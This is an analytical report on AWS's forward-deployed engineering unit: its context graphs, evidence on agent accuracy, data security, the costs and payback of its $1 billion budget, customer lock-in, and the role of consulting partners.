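People then review the draft. AWS typically finds 200 to 300 links per 1,000 columns, so an airline with 10,000 columns would have 2,000 to 3,000 to check. At a minute each, that would take one person 33 to 50 hours. Checking only the links with low scores would be faster, but reviewers could miss wrong links that the model scored highly. For example, the model could easily mistake a captain's landing time for the end of work, since the two are usually less than an hour apart.

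Some disagreements about what a term means have no technical answer. *AWS and the End of the Naive Agent* (Shimmin, 2026) gives the example of "net revenue", which sales and accounting staff define differently. AWS's Context Ontology Accelerator flags such contradictions for the customer's experts to resolve.

The team publishes the approved graph as a numbered version, so it can see what changed and return to an earlier version. Agents can then query the graph.

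### What AWS Context does

AWS now sells much of this process as a product called AWS Context. AWS's *Context intelligence for your data and AI agents at scale* (2026) announced it in June as "coming soon". The product automatically maps the links in a company's data, and employees responsible for the data review those links before agents use them. AWS based the product on the graph behind Amazon Quick, its AI assistant for office workers.

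AWS made the product generally available in December, according to *AWS launches context graph to help AI agents on data* (Lagonsin, 2026). Creating and storing a graph is free for supported AWS databases and analytics services. Customers can also import their own ontologies, but AWS still labels that feature a preview.

Constellation expected AWS Context to play a large part in AWS FDE projects, but the unit started work five months before the product was generally available. The first pods must have used an early version or built their own layers from other tools. Customers who worked with those pods should ask whether AWS will move their graphs to the finished product and who will check that the rules still work afterwards.

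An agent using AWS Context has the same permissions as the person it works for. A crew scheduler's agent could read pilots' working hours but not their medical files. These limits are sensible, but they can leave the agent with only some of the facts. If the scheduler can't see training records, the agent should say it doesn't know whether Captain Ortiz is allowed to fly a 737, instead of assuming that Ortiz is.

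Users can also trace each answer to its source. AWS's example is an agent that assesses a water-damage claim and cites the exact policy clause. Such citations would help the insurer with the burst-pipe claims only if the insurer has added its unwritten rule about hidden leaks to the graph.

### When the rule changes and nobody updates the graph

Suppose the airline agrees with its pilots to raise the minimum rest to 11 hours from 1 June. It updates the operations manual but not the graph. On 10 June a captain finishes work at 20:00 and must report at 06:30 the next day. The agent calculates 10.5 hours of rest and approves the flight under the old rule. The scheduler may trust the answer more because the agent cites an approved rule.

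Deleting the old rule on 1 June would cause a different problem. If an inspector asks in July whether the May rosters were legal, the agent needs the rule that applied in May. The graph should therefore keep both rules with their dates, and agents should use the one that applied on the date in question.

The airline must also remove every old route to the 10-hour rule. The system in *Living Context Graphs* (2026) redirects links to the new rule and removes outdated ones, so that an agent can't reach the old rule by another path. Even that may not be enough, because old information also survives in saved results, according to *ChurnBench* (2026), a test of how agents cope with changing company data. If the airline calculates a list of available captains every night, the list made on 31 May will still use the old rule the next morning, even if somebody updates the graph at midnight.

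*What Happens When the Model Eats the Stack?* (2026) discusses several ways to keep such a layer current, including checking a definition whenever an agent uses it. The airline could do this for rest rules and check the terms in its marketing reports only once a week. The paper treats the best choice as an open research question, since frequent checks cost more and slow the agent down.

AWS Context also learns from use. It ranks sources by how often agents rely on them, and when one agent finds a correct way to combine tables, others can use it without a person's help. This could also spread mistakes. If many agents wrongly measure rest from landing to take-off, that method could rise in the ranking because it is popular.

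Amazon presents the graph as a way to keep expertise in the customer's code when employees leave. But somebody still has to notice that the pilots' agreement has changed. *Towards Trustworthy AI Agents through Ontologies, Knowledge Graphs and Agent Memory Management* (2026), a joint statement from a research summit, lists as an open question how experts, engineers and agents should share responsibility for an ontology's correctness. Until researchers have a better answer, the airline should make one person responsible for each important rule. For the rule on pilots' rest, this could be the manager who negotiates with the pilots, who will know about a change first.

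### Evidence that the layer makes agents more accurate

The Spanish bank BBVA tested AWS Context on questions about the risk that loan applicants will default. Lagonsin quotes the bank's head of data for AI as saying that agents with only raw data got 54 percent of answers right. With AWS Context they got 89 percent, and up to 97 percent after corrections. The quotation doesn't include the number of questions or whether the bank used new ones after the corrections. If it reused the old ones, the 97 percent partly measures whether the agents remembered the corrections.

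The manufacturer 3M reported that its agents' accuracy on its "top questions" doubled, so they must have answered at most half of those questions correctly before.

*Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (Rumiantsau and Fokeev, 2026) reports a more detailed comparison. Three AI models each answered 100 questions about a retailer's data, once with only a description of the tables and once with an added document that explained the business terms. The paper also summarises a test by dbt Labs on an insurance database and one by Databricks on supply-chain data.

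| Test | Without the added context | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Rumiantsau and Fokeev, three models, 100 questions | 45.5–50.5% | 67.7–68.7% |
| dbt Labs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.0% | 98.2% |
| dbt Labs, GPT-5.3-Codex | 84.1% | 100% |
| Databricks, 15 questions | 53% | 100% |

Rumiantsau and Fokeev work for Cube, which sells semantic layers, and dbt Labs and Databricks also sell products in this field. In an older test, from 2024, the drug maker Bayer, which was using such a system for its own work, raised GPT-4's accuracy from 8.3 to 78.3 percent on 60 questions about drug safety. Accuracy improved in all of these tests, so the benefit is probably real, but its size varies too much for customers to predict how much they would gain.

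The advantage of using an ontology may shrink as models improve. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 16.7 percent on the insurance test without an ontology and 54.2 percent with one, a gain of 37.5 points. The gains in dbt Labs' test were 8 and 16 points, though dbt Labs had also tidied the data. Still, even a better model can't infer the terms of a pilots' agreement it has never seen.

The type of mistake matters too. In dbt Labs' test, when agents with a semantic layer failed, they usually declined to answer, while agents without one gave wrong numbers confidently. The scheduler has to look up the captain's hours if the airline's agent declines, but a tired captain may fly if the agent wrongly answers yes.

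Rumiantsau and Fokeev gave the models a four-kilobyte text file, about two pages long, rather than a knowledge graph. A company that wants an agent to answer questions about one database could start by writing a good two-page document, though even with theirs, the models got almost a third of the questions wrong. A graph becomes more useful when the facts are spread across many systems, as the captain's are.

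*AgentOnto* (2026) offers better evidence on what the layer must contain. Ontologies that explained the business but had no links to the database produced correct analyses 16 to 22 percent of the time. A system with the links but no business knowledge found the right data in 88 percent of cases on one dataset, yet got 14.5 percent of its analyses right. The pod's engineers can supply most of the links, but they need the customer's experts for the business knowledge.

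Plain names also help. *What Does an Ontology Catch?* (2026) tested seven models on Rhea, a public database of chemical reactions, and on a copy that disguised the familiar names. Accuracy was 2 to 62 points lower on the disguised copy, with a median drop of 35. A company's private codes are as unfamiliar to a model as disguised names, so results on public data may overstate how well a model would do on an airline's data.

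However, more context does not always help. *Ontology-Constrained Neural Reasoning in Enterprise Agentic Systems* (2026) reports one case in which an ontology interfered with a Claude model's existing knowledge of business metrics. The pod should therefore run the same test questions with and without the graph before handing it over.

### Data security

Amazon promises hardware-based isolation, end-to-end encryption and data that never leave the customer's "governance framework". Hardware isolation uses the design of the machines to keep one customer's programs apart from other customers'. Encryption makes data unreadable without the key. Neither will stop an agent from misusing data the customer has allowed it to read, so the airline also needs to set permissions carefully.

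The last promise is imprecise. A governance framework is a set of rules, so data could presumably move to another system and still be covered by those rules. A customer that needs its data to stay in one account or country should have that written into the contract.

AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, made a stronger claim at re:Invent: "Not even Amazon employees can access your data" (Albertson, 2026, *AWS builds out AI strategy with data management, context and on-prem Anthropic*). This can't be literally true of an AWS FDE project, because the pod's engineers are Amazon employees and need to see at least some data to do their work. The claim makes more sense for the staff who run AWS's data centres. The airline decides what the pod can see. It could give the engineers disguised pilot records, log what they open, and close their accounts on the project's last day.

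### What AWS may reuse for other customers

Amazon's announcement also claims that each customer project "compounds intelligence for their next." This probably means that a customer's first project helps with its own second one. AWS similarly says that AWS Context shares what it learns across one customer's organisation. None of this requires data to leave the customer.

But AWS also wants to use what it learns from one customer to help others. It asks its engineers to turn their work into patterns that other AWS teams can reuse, and Amazon advertises that these engineers bring lessons from "millions of customer use cases". Amazon doesn't explain in the announcement how it distinguishes a customer's confidential knowledge from AWS's general experience. Palantir told its investors in 2020 that it reused what it learned from each customer.

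AWS could clearly reuse some work without revealing anything about the airline, such as a connector to a common crew-scheduling program or a test that checks whether a graph contains outdated rules. It clearly shouldn't reuse the pilots' working hours or the terms of a private agreement. Since the customer owns the code written for it, the contract should also state whether AWS may copy the connector.

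The airline has less control over what the engineers remember. Suppose the pod discovers that the airline avoids most of its Friday cancellations by keeping two spare captains in Denver. An engineer who later works for a rival could suggest the same thing without taking any files. The airline could ask AWS not to send the same people to a competitor for a year. But if every airline did this, AWS's engineers would take much longer to learn the industry, and each airline would get a less experienced pod.

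## What the $1 billion pays for and how AWS earns it back

AWS has named four uses for its $1 billion: engineering teams, market development funds, cash and credits, and money for partners. Constellation Research listed them at the launch. AWS has not published how much it will spend on each, or over how many years.

### What the money covers

The engineering money pays mainly for people. Suppliers spend market development funds on finding customers, often through partners. For example, AWS might pay a consulting firm to run a workshop for insurers on AI agents. Cash could cover part of a customer's project, and credits work like vouchers for AWS services. An insurer with $50,000 in credits could run a new agent for some time before receiving a bill.

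Part of the partners' share pays for training them in AWS's methods, according to Channel Dive. Julia Chen told Haranas that the $1 billion also covers projects that partners deliver, alone or jointly with AWS. Partner firms receive some of the money but don't contribute any, so the description of the unit as having "no partner firms attached" in The Next Web's *AWS is spending $1bn to put its engineers inside customers’ offices* (2026) is accurate only about the source of the funding.

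The split matters because a dollar of credits usually costs AWS less than a dollar of salary. In its third-quarter results, Amazon (2026) reported that AWS made $17.8 billion in operating income on $46.0 billion in sales, so each dollar of sales cost it about 61 cents. At that rate, $200 million in credits would cost AWS about $122 million. The cost is higher when AWS is short of computing capacity, because it could have sold that capacity to somebody else. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors in October that customers were "gobbling it up" almost as fast as AWS could install it (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*).

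Some of the $1 billion may not be new money. If the total includes the salaries of staff who came from the Generative AI Innovation Center and AWS's product teams, Amazon was already paying part of it. AWS also hasn't said whether the $1 billion is its spending before or after subtracting customers' fees. If the unit spent $1 billion and collected $600 million in fees, for example, its net cost to Amazon would be $400 million.

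Amazon can easily afford the full $1 billion, which is about five days of AWS's operating income. D'Innocenzio reports that the company plans $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, mostly on data centres for AI, up from $128 billion in 2025. In July it raised the plan by about $20 billion, or 20 times the unit's budget. Investors have more reason to worry about the data centres than about the unit. Over the 12 months to September, Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, was negative $42.4 billion.

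This may be why Amazon's top managers have said little about the unit in public. Amazon (2026) listed it among many highlights in its second-quarter results, again without giving a period or a breakdown for the $1 billion. Neither Jassy nor the finance chief, Brian Olsavsky, mentioned it in prepared remarks to investors that day, according to the transcript published by VectorShift.

### Hundreds of engineers at first, thousands later

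The Next Web reported that the unit would start with "thousands" of engineers, but Brian Mitchell told Constellation Research it would start with hundreds. The larger number is therefore probably a target. AWS has not published a headcount since the launch.

Suppose, for illustration, that an engineer costs AWS $400,000 a year in salary, shares, benefits, travel and management. If the whole $1 billion went to engineers, it would pay for 500 of them for five years, 1,000 for two and a half years, or 2,500 for one year. Some of the money goes to partners and credits, so without income from customers, a unit with thousands of engineers would use it up in about a year or less. AWS must therefore expect to charge substantial fees, add to its "initial" $1 billion, or grow slowly.

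AWS gave no pay range in its advertisement on AbilityLinks. In April, Deloitte offered $113,000 to $208,000 for a mid-level forward-deployed engineer in Connecticut to work on AWS projects. The median advertised salary for forward-deployed engineers is $188,000. An assumed cost of $400,000 per engineer is about twice that. This is reasonable for a senior engineer who receives Amazon shares and travels up to half the time, but probably too high for a junior one.

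AWS intends to fill some of the unit's jobs from outside and others by moving its own staff. Amazon has cut more than 30,000 corporate jobs since October 2025, as Bensinger noted, and AWS has not said whether it offered any of those employees a place in the unit. Even if the unit grew to 3,000 people, all hired from outside, it would replace only a tenth of the jobs Amazon cut.

Other employers want the same engineers. Bensinger cites a LinkedIn report that demand for forward-deployed engineers and similar roles grew 42-fold from 2023 to 2025. Growth like that is possible only from a small base. For example, 100 openings in 2023 would have become 4,200 in 2025, still few compared with openings for ordinary software engineers. But people with several years' experience are probably scarce, because hardly anyone was doing the job that long ago.

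AWS can avoid some of this competition by moving engineers from its product teams, but while they are with a customer, they can't improve the products that every customer uses. The Next Web described the new jobs as senior and client-facing. However, AWS asks its senior engineers to mentor "junior FDEs", so some pods will include less experienced people. Because the customer pays for a result rather than for named engineers, it has reason to ask who will be in the pod before it signs.

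### Who pays when a project overruns

Because AWS charges a fixed price based on outcomes, it earns less when a project takes longer. At the same assumed cost of $400,000 a year per engineer, a pod of five or six people, counted as 5.5, costs AWS about $6,000 a day, or $270,000 over 45 calendar days.

Suppose the insurer agrees to pay $350,000 for an agent that settles burst-pipe claims. AWS makes $80,000 if the pod finishes on day 45. A 13-day delay wipes out nearly all of that profit, and if the project takes 90 days, AWS loses about $190,000. Under hourly billing, the insurer would pay for the extra 45 days.

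Forrester says that any supplier whose pay depends on the outcome takes on the risk that the new system won't work with the old ones, a risk customers have usually carried themselves. This benefits the customer, but how much depends on what counts as an outcome, and AWS has not published a standard contract or a price list.

A fixed price could mean that the insurer pays $350,000 once the agent works, or that it pays only if the agent reduces the cost of handling claims. AWS bears the cost of a technical delay under both contracts, but under the second it also loses money if the agent works but nobody uses it. Amazon wrote at the launch that it structures projects around "shared goals and business results", which could describe either contract.

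Tying payment to business results is hard. If the winter is mild, fewer pipes burst, and the insurer spends less on claims whether or not the agent works well. The two sides could measure the cost per claim instead, but the agent might reduce that by refusing valid claims. A better contract would combine the cost per claim with a limit on wrong decisions, and name someone other than AWS to check a sample of the decisions.

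They also have to agree on who caused a delay. If the pod waits three weeks for permission to read the photograph archive, AWS will probably want the insurer to pay for the lost time, about $126,000 on these assumptions. AWS should pay for time the pod spends repairing its own code. Many projects will have both kinds of delay, so the contract should give the insurer a deadline for each decision and state what happens if the insurer misses one.

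A fixed price also gives the supplier a reason to do less. A pod running late could leave out claims with handwritten invoices and propose handling them as a second project. The insurer can prevent this by specifying in the contract which types of claim the pod must handle. Even then, the insurer bears part of any overrun, because its claims handlers and engineers have to keep working with the pod and the savings start later.

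### How much cloud spending would repay a pod

AWS can recover its costs from the fee, from the customer's later spending on its cloud, or both. The later spending continues because the agents keep running after the engineers leave. Each time the insurer's agent handles a claim, the insurer pays AWS for using an AI model, reading the database, and storing the photographs and a record of the decision.

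Amazon's managers expect AI to increase spending on ordinary cloud services too. Olsavsky told investors in July that "we see a strong linkage between AI spend and core growth", where "core" means everything AWS sells apart from AI. In October Jassy described the same pattern as a flywheel (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q3 Earnings*). Customers put their data in AWS, run AI close to the data, and then need more computing, storage and networking for their agents.

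AWS's operating margin was 38.7 percent in the third quarter. If additional sales earned the same margin and the customer paid no fee, AWS would need about $700,000 of them to recover the $270,000 cost of a pod. The table shows the result under other assumptions. The fees and costs are invented, and only the 38.7 percent comes from AWS's accounts.

| Case | Cost left to recover | Margin | Extra cloud spending needed |
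|---|---|---|---|
| 45 days, no fee | $270,000 | 38.7% | $700,000 |
| 90 days, no fee | $540,000 | 38.7% | $1.4 million |
| 45 days, fee of $200,000 | $70,000 | 38.7% | $180,000 |
| 45 days, no fee, lower margin | $270,000 | 20% | $1.35 million |

The lower margin matters because AI services may earn less than AWS's average. Jassy said in October that AI margins were "rapidly improving" and ahead of where the core business had been at a similar stage, but this doesn't show how high they are now. The table leaves out the time engineers spend between projects. If they work with customers only 80 percent of the time, the cost of each 45-day project rises to about $340,000.

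One successful agent may bring in far less than $700,000. Suppose the insurer handles 30,000 burst-pipe claims a year and pays AWS 50 cents for each. AWS would receive $15,000 a year and keep about $5,800 of it. Without a fee, it would need more than 46 years to recover the cost of the pod.

AWS therefore needs either a fee that covers most of its costs or customers who go on to buy much more. If the insurer also moved its thirty-year-old mainframe to AWS and spent $300,000 a year running it there, AWS would recover the $270,000 in a little over two years. That is similar to the payback period Jassy gave investors in July for servers and networking gear, which was a little less than three years. Such a move is plausible, since Jassy said in October that AWS was seeing mainframe moves and that about 85 percent of the world's IT spending was still outside the cloud.

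This gives AWS a reason to choose customers that still have a lot to move to its cloud. An insurer that already runs everything on AWS has less new spending to offer than one with three old data centres, even if both need the same agent. The first insurer may have to pay a higher fee or wait longer for a pod.

Only spending that would not have happened otherwise should count towards recovering the $1 billion. If the insurer had already decided to move its mainframe, AWS should not credit the pod with the resulting spending. AWS could estimate the effect by comparing customers who had a pod with similar customers who did not, but it would have to account for companies hiring engineers when they are already about to expand.

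Outsiders will have trouble seeing any of this in AWS's results. If AWS collected no fees, it would need about $2.6 billion in additional sales at its third-quarter margin to recover the $1 billion, probably over several years. Its sales rose by $3.8 billion from the second quarter to the third. The Next Web expected proof of the unit's success in "next year's numbers", but unless AWS reports the unit's results separately, even a complete success or failure would be too small to notice.

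### Whether customers can leave

The later spending that repays AWS could become a problem for customers. Forrester argues that companies such as AWS, Microsoft and Palantir use embedded engineers to "optimize for consumption and stickiness". The engineering is useful, but each project puts more of the customer's data, workflows, security rules and business knowledge on the supplier's platform. That makes moving to a competitor more expensive, so the supplier has less need to keep its prices low.

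AWS replies that customers own what the pod builds, can run it themselves, and gain skills they can use "to innovate independently", as Amazon put it at the launch.

AWS could keep its promise that customers won't need its engineers, and Forrester could still be right to worry that they will need its cloud. Amazon says the finished systems run in the customer's "own AWS environment". The insurer's staff could run, repair and extend the claims agent for ten years without calling AWS, and the insurer could still be paying AWS every month because moving the agent would be too expensive.

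Jassy told investors that customers want to switch between AI models, and he presented AWS's Bedrock service as the way to do it. A customer on Bedrock can replace an Anthropic model with one from OpenAI, but it pays AWS for either one.

How hard it is to leave AWS depends on which tools the pod chooses. Amazon's third-quarter results describe Strands harness, an open-source kit for building agents that can run on a developer's own machine, on AWS, or "on a provider of their choice". An agent built with it should be fairly easy to move. The pod could also use Bedrock Managed Agents, a service in which AWS runs much of the machinery. That would save work during the 45 days, but the insurer would have to replace that machinery if it left.

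| Part of the system | How easily it could move to another cloud |
|---|---|
| Test claims with agreed answers | Easily, since they are ordinary data |
| Written rules and design documents | Easily, apart from instructions that refer to AWS tools |
| Agent code | Mostly, if the pod used open tools; much less if it relied on AWS's managed services |
| AI model | Often, since other clouds sell some of the same models, but the agent needs testing again |
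| Knowledge graph | The facts and definitions could move if AWS exports them in a standard format; the links to AWS databases need rebuilding |
| Permissions, alarms and logs | With difficulty, because each cloud has its own systems for these |
| Trained staff | Mostly, though they would have to learn new tools |

The Miami Herald's warning that moving would mean starting again is therefore too strong. The insurer would keep its rule about hidden leaks, its test claims and much of its code, which are among the slowest things to produce. AI coding agents should also make it cheaper to rewrite the rest, but they can't do much to shorten the security team's approvals or the weeks of running old and new systems side by side.

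Even a moderate switching cost can keep a customer from leaving AWS. Suppose the insurer pays AWS $300,000 a year, a competitor offers the same services for 10 percent less, and moving costs $200,000. The insurer would need almost seven years to recover the cost of the move, so it would probably stay. AWS could therefore charge somewhat more than its competitor without losing the business. If the insurer later adds nine agents that use the same knowledge graph, it may have to move all ten together or keep two copies of the graph in sync while it moves them one at a time.

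Many customers will accept this. A company that already keeps its data on AWS gains little from an agent that could run elsewhere, and avoiding every AWS service would take time the pod needs for testing. The insurer should still find out what leaving AWS would involve while the engineers are there to explain it. In the last week, it could ask the pod to run the agent outside AWS on 20 old claims, using disguised data, and list everything that stops working.

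## The role of consulting partners

Many companies hire another firm to set up their AWS systems. The insurer with the burst-pipe claims, for example, might have paid a consulting firm to move its website to AWS five years ago and might still pay that firm monthly to run it. AWS calls such firms partners. Its official partner network, which also includes software makers, has more than 140,000 members, according to *AWS’ Forward Deployed Engineers Is A ‘Force Multiplier For Partners’* (Haranas, 2026).

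This work can be worth more than the cloud services themselves. AWS cites research by the analyst firm Omdia showing that partners can make up to $7.13 in sales for each dollar a customer spends on AWS. If the insurer spent $300,000 a year on AWS, its partners could make up to about $2.1 million in sales from related work, though few would reach the maximum.

A partner that expected to build the insurer's claims agent could lose the job to an AWS pod. People in the industry use the term channel conflict when a supplier competes with the firms that sell and install its products. When Channel Dive suggested that AWS might be "eating their lunch", Francessca Vasquez replied that AWS was "setting the table" with partners.

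### From joint teams to partner-led projects

AWS can staff a project with its own engineers, a mix of its own and a partner's, or only a partner's. In June, Vasquez told Channel Dive that the first two arrangements were normal. She said she could "envision" customers who wanted a partner to lead, but added, "I don't think we're fully there yet."

AWS had a program for partner-led projects by late July. Pinapala describes it as an extension of the $1 billion investment to "strategic consulting partners", which build dedicated teams of engineers with AWS credentials. AWS was probably already working on the program when Vasquez spoke, because four weeks is a short time to design one.

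According to the AWS partner blog, the Generative AI Innovation Center had an alliance of partner firms before AWS formed the unit. The alliance combined the center's methods with the firms' knowledge of particular industries. Vasquez named Caylent, Slalom and Quantiphi as firms that had worked with the center and joined the new effort.

Taimur Rashid told CRN that AWS brings software engineering, applied science and three years of experience with customers' AI projects, while partners bring "existing relationships, industry depth and operational reach". An existing relationship could save a lot of time at the insurer, because a partner that has maintained the mainframe for ten years knows how its records work and who can grant access to them. Without that partner, an AWS pod might spend a third of its 45 days learning this.

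### Three pathways and two levels of credential

In October, AWS introduced credentials for partners' engineers, with three training pathways. Haranas lists what each pathway covers, and the last column of the table shows how that applies to the insurer.

| Pathway | Skills | Example at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Ground | Trusted data, business systems, ontologies and business context | The agent finds the right policy on the mainframe and applies the rule about hidden leaks |
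| Orchestrate | Dependable agents, tools, workflows, identity and recovery from faults | The agent doesn't pay a claim twice if the connection fails during the payment |
| Prove | Evaluation, monitoring, security, policy and human control | A claims handler can see why the agent refused a claim and can overrule it |

Each pathway has two levels, FDE Validated and FDE Advanced. Engineers earn them by completing practical tasks in a computing environment that AWS provides, so finishing a course or passing a multiple-choice test isn't enough. This is a sensible way to test technical skill, because an engineer who can define a failed payment may not be able to fix one.

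The credentials became available more than two months after AWS began promising "AWS-credentialed" teams. Partners' engineers may have held other AWS certificates in the meantime, but a customer that hired a partner in August probably couldn't ask for proof of these particular skills.

The AWS pathways also leave out part of the job. In *AWS Star Caylent's FDE Push Drives Millions In AI ROI* (Haranas, 2026), Caylent's chief executive, Val Henderson, says a forward-deployed engineer needs excellent engineering, fluency with AI and a "very high customer IQ". The pathways mostly cover the first two, so an engineer could pass every test and still fail to persuade the insurer's two offices to agree on a rule. Caylent has its own training and badges to fill this gap, and a customer can check for the skill by interviewing the engineers and calling a previous client.

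### The Competency and the partner's harness

AWS gives credentials to individual engineers and competencies to whole firms. Julia Chen told Haranas that the FDE Competency answers a question customers were asking: "What's the bar for an FDE?" To get it, a firm needs:

- Advanced or Premier status, the upper two of the three partner tiers, which AWS bases on revenue, competencies and certifications, according to ITPro's *Channel focus*
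- AWS's existing AI Competency and Data Competency
- a dedicated forward-deployed practice whose engineers hold AWS credentials
- a record of completed projects for AWS customers
- a delivery method it can repeat, including a harness of its own.

The harness is a kit that the firm reuses across projects. Chen said it should contain ontologies for the customer's field, tools for testing and operating agents, context graphs, and MCP servers. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting AI agents to other software. AWS also expects partners to build agents that help with their own work, such as one that suggests design decisions during a project.

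Suppose a partner finishes the burst-pipe agent and then builds a hail-damage agent for a second insurer. The partner can reuse its mainframe connector, its testing program, and an ontology that records how policies, properties and claims relate, but not the first insurer's test claims or rule about hidden leaks. If the reusable parts took 30 of the first project's 90 days, the second project might take 60. A partner that charges both insurers the same fixed price would keep the savings, while one that charges by the hour would earn a third less from the second project.

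Ruba Borno told Haranas that AWS wants partners to adopt a new way of working instead of "the same old business model". The harness is probably the most important part of that change, because it gives a consulting firm a reason to write reusable code. It also brings the firm closer to Palantir's model.

Code ownership is more complicated when a partner does the work. When AWS does it, the customer owns what the pod builds, but Chen said that a partner should "own permanently" the harness it builds during a project. At the insurer, the claims agent and the partner's monitoring tools might be parts of the same system. AWS promises that customers of Competency partners can run and extend their systems on their own, which would be difficult if the partner took the monitoring tools with it. The contract should therefore list which parts the insurer owns and give the insurer a permanent right to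 use and change the rest.

AWS has automated much of the review of applications. Chen said this cuts processing time by 70 percent, the same figure AWS gave earlier for software that checks partners' documents for its AI specialisation. Such software can probably detect a missing certificate more reliably than it can detect that a firm's tests are too easy, so customers still have reason to ask for results from a finished project.

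### What four partners expect to gain

The four partners that Haranas quoted all welcomed the unit, and all of them have something to gain from it.

World Wide Technology, a supplier with $20 billion in sales, plans to apply for the Competency. Joshua Bushman, the senior director who thought AWS's timetable was possible, said the Competency "unlocks funding mechanisms" and that AWS would bring certified partners into projects it leads. His company already has a Forward Deployed Unit that places engineers with clients, so it mainly wants AWS's money, introductions and approval for work it has already started.

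Intuitive.AI, a New Jersey firm, placed about 42 forward-deployed engineers in one month, enough to fill seven or eight pods of the size AWS uses. Its chief executive, Jay Modh, said they were working on "very large-scale Fortune 100 projects" and that his firm and AWS were investing and selling together. Placements on that scale show that partners were getting substantial work by October, though Modh gave no results from the projects.

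Caylent has about 125 forward-deployed engineers and plans to train another 200 of its architects and engineers for the role. That would bring the total to about 325, enough for roughly 60 pods. AWS started its own unit with "hundreds". Most of these people already work at Caylent, so the plan adds less capacity to the industry than it appears to. Henderson acknowledges the temptation to "slap an FDE title on this person" and says Caylent looks closely at the skills each person needs.

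Caylent's main example is Smarsh, which helps financial firms keep their communications within the rules. Caylent built Smarsh a system that uses AI throughout software development, from requirements to security checks. According to Haranas, it freed "up to $10 million" of engineering and product capacity in its first year and cut the rate at which faults escaped testing by 40 percent. The $10 million is the value of staff time that Smarsh could use for other work, not a reduction in costs. The project does show that a partner can do this kind of work on AWS's technology without an AWS pod in charge.

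Sepehr Noorizadeh, president of the Texas firm BizCloud Experts, offered the fullest defence of AWS. He called the unit a "force multiplier" and expected it to produce joint sales. He had left AWS for BizCloud in April after four years, less than three months before the unit's launch. He therefore knows how AWS deals with partners, but he also said he had "bet my chips" on their success.

### Whether AWS will take partners' work

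Noorizadeh mainly argues that AWS will help a customer reach an answer quickly, and then "someone's going to have to go deploy it at scale". He describes the AWS unit as a team for rapid prototyping. If he is right, AWS would build a claims agent for one of the insurer's offices, and a partner would extend it to the other 20.

But AWS promises a production system that the customer can run alone. If it delivers one, the insurer will need less help from a partner to run that agent than Noorizadeh expects. The partner's best opportunity would then be the next project, perhaps an agent for storm damage, but AWS hopes to stay for further projects too. Vasquez's prediction that most customers will want mixed teams is more reassuring for partners, because one that works on the first agent has a good chance of being hired for the second.

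Borno says there is "absolutely more demand than supply". Caylent's retraining of 200 people supports her, since it wouldn't retrain them without expecting work for them. While there are too few engineers, AWS can take a project without leaving a partner idle. The shortage may not last, though, because AWS wants thousands of engineers of its own, partners are training more, and coding agents let each engineer do more. The shortage also makes AWS and its partners compete to hire the same people, so Caylent could lose its best engineers to AWS even if it kept all its customers.

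AWS's finances give partners a better reason for optimism, because AWS earns money from the insurer's cloud use no matter who builds the agent. On the earlier assumptions, a 45-day pod costs AWS about $270,000. Giving a partner $100,000 towards the same project would save AWS $170,000 and, if the partner did equally good work, bring in the same cloud customer. AWS therefore has little reason to do all the work itself, but it may keep the projects that would help it learn most about its products or bring in the largest customers, and partners would most like to have those projects too.

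Partners are also better placed to help customers change how they work. At re:Invent, Julia White told Millward that there was "huge demand for our partners" in redesigning business processes around agents. Henderson said that Caylent's engineers begin by asking why a client's workflows are the way they are, which takes time. A partner that has known the insurer for years can spend six months persuading its managers to drop an unnecessary approval, which a pod that leaves after 45 days can't do.

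AWS will soon have more information about what partners contribute. *AWS' 10 Big Partner Launches At re:Invent 2026* (Haranas, 2026) describes a tool that tags the AWS revenue each partner brings in, which AWS previously estimated. AWS will start using these figures to calculate partners' incentive payments in 2027. A partner could then show that its work at the insurer produced $300,000 of cloud spending. But credit is harder to divide when a partner and AWS's engineers work on the same project, and partners will want to know how it will be divided before they agree to share one. Paying by revenue also rewards a partner for choosing a design that uses more of AWS's services, even if a cheaper one would serve the insurer just as well.

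Another new tool lets partners upload a list of companies they hope to sell to and see which ones AWS already knows. Chen compared it to a "clean room" and said AWS would never see a company that doesn't match its records. Her assurance did not cover companies that do match, which are the ones AWS could most easily offer a pod. A cautious partner should therefore ask who at AWS can see its matches.

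If AWS becomes a rival, large consulting firms have more options than a 50-person firm with one main supplier. Deloitte named its own forward-deployed practice in December 2025, six months before AWS launched its unit, and Capgemini is among the investors in OpenAI's deployment company, according to Forrester. Channel Dive reported that AWS has also spent a year courting Bain, McKinsey and BCG through an invitation-only programme based on business results.

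### Smaller partners and smaller customers

Regional managed service providers run customers' systems for a regular fee, and regional value-added resellers sell other companies' products along with their own services. Channel Dive was unsure whether AWS would build its programme "with them or around them". Asked about these firms, Vasquez said partner-led work wasn't "fully there yet".

The Competency has not removed that doubt. Firms in the lowest tier can't apply, and firms in the upper tiers first need two other competencies and completed projects. These conditions protect customers from inexperienced suppliers, but they also favour firms that already have large clients. A small reseller needs projects to earn the Competency, but AWS helps firms that already have it to find projects.

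Smaller customers may need a different service. The newsletter writer shyanming, in *"Self-Sufficient When We Leave" Has a Floor*, argues that building a system and leaving works only for a customer that "can take the keys". Other companies need somebody to keep operating the system for them. For example, an AWS pod could build a website agent for the car dealer with 12 showrooms and two developers, but if both developers are on holiday when the agent starts quoting old prices, the dealer needs someone to call.

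Partners have begun to sell this kind of help. Innovative Solutions (2026), an AWS partner in Rochester, New York, launched a service for "growing businesses" eight days after AWS announced its unit. Its engineers build AI systems, then manage and improve them. The firm is in AWS's top partner tier, and AWS lists it with IBM and PwC as an AI Competency partner, so a supplier can meet at least some of the conditions for the new Competency without serving only large companies.

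Another partner, Clearscale, rents out a senior forward-deployed engineer for a flat monthly subscription, sold through AWS's online marketplace. The dealer could hire one engineer for three months rather than hire a whole pod. It would pay for any delay, but it could change its requirements without negotiating a new price.

Chen told ChannelE2E that partners should sell more managed services and advice after a system goes live, and that customers pay up to 20 percent more for partners with a proven ability to deliver results. A small firm that looks after agents for 30 local businesses could do well without the FDE Competency and faces little threat from a pod. Medium-sized firms that make most of their money from building a large company's first AI system have more to lose, since AWS now offers to do the same job.

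## AWS offers the unit to African companies, August 2026

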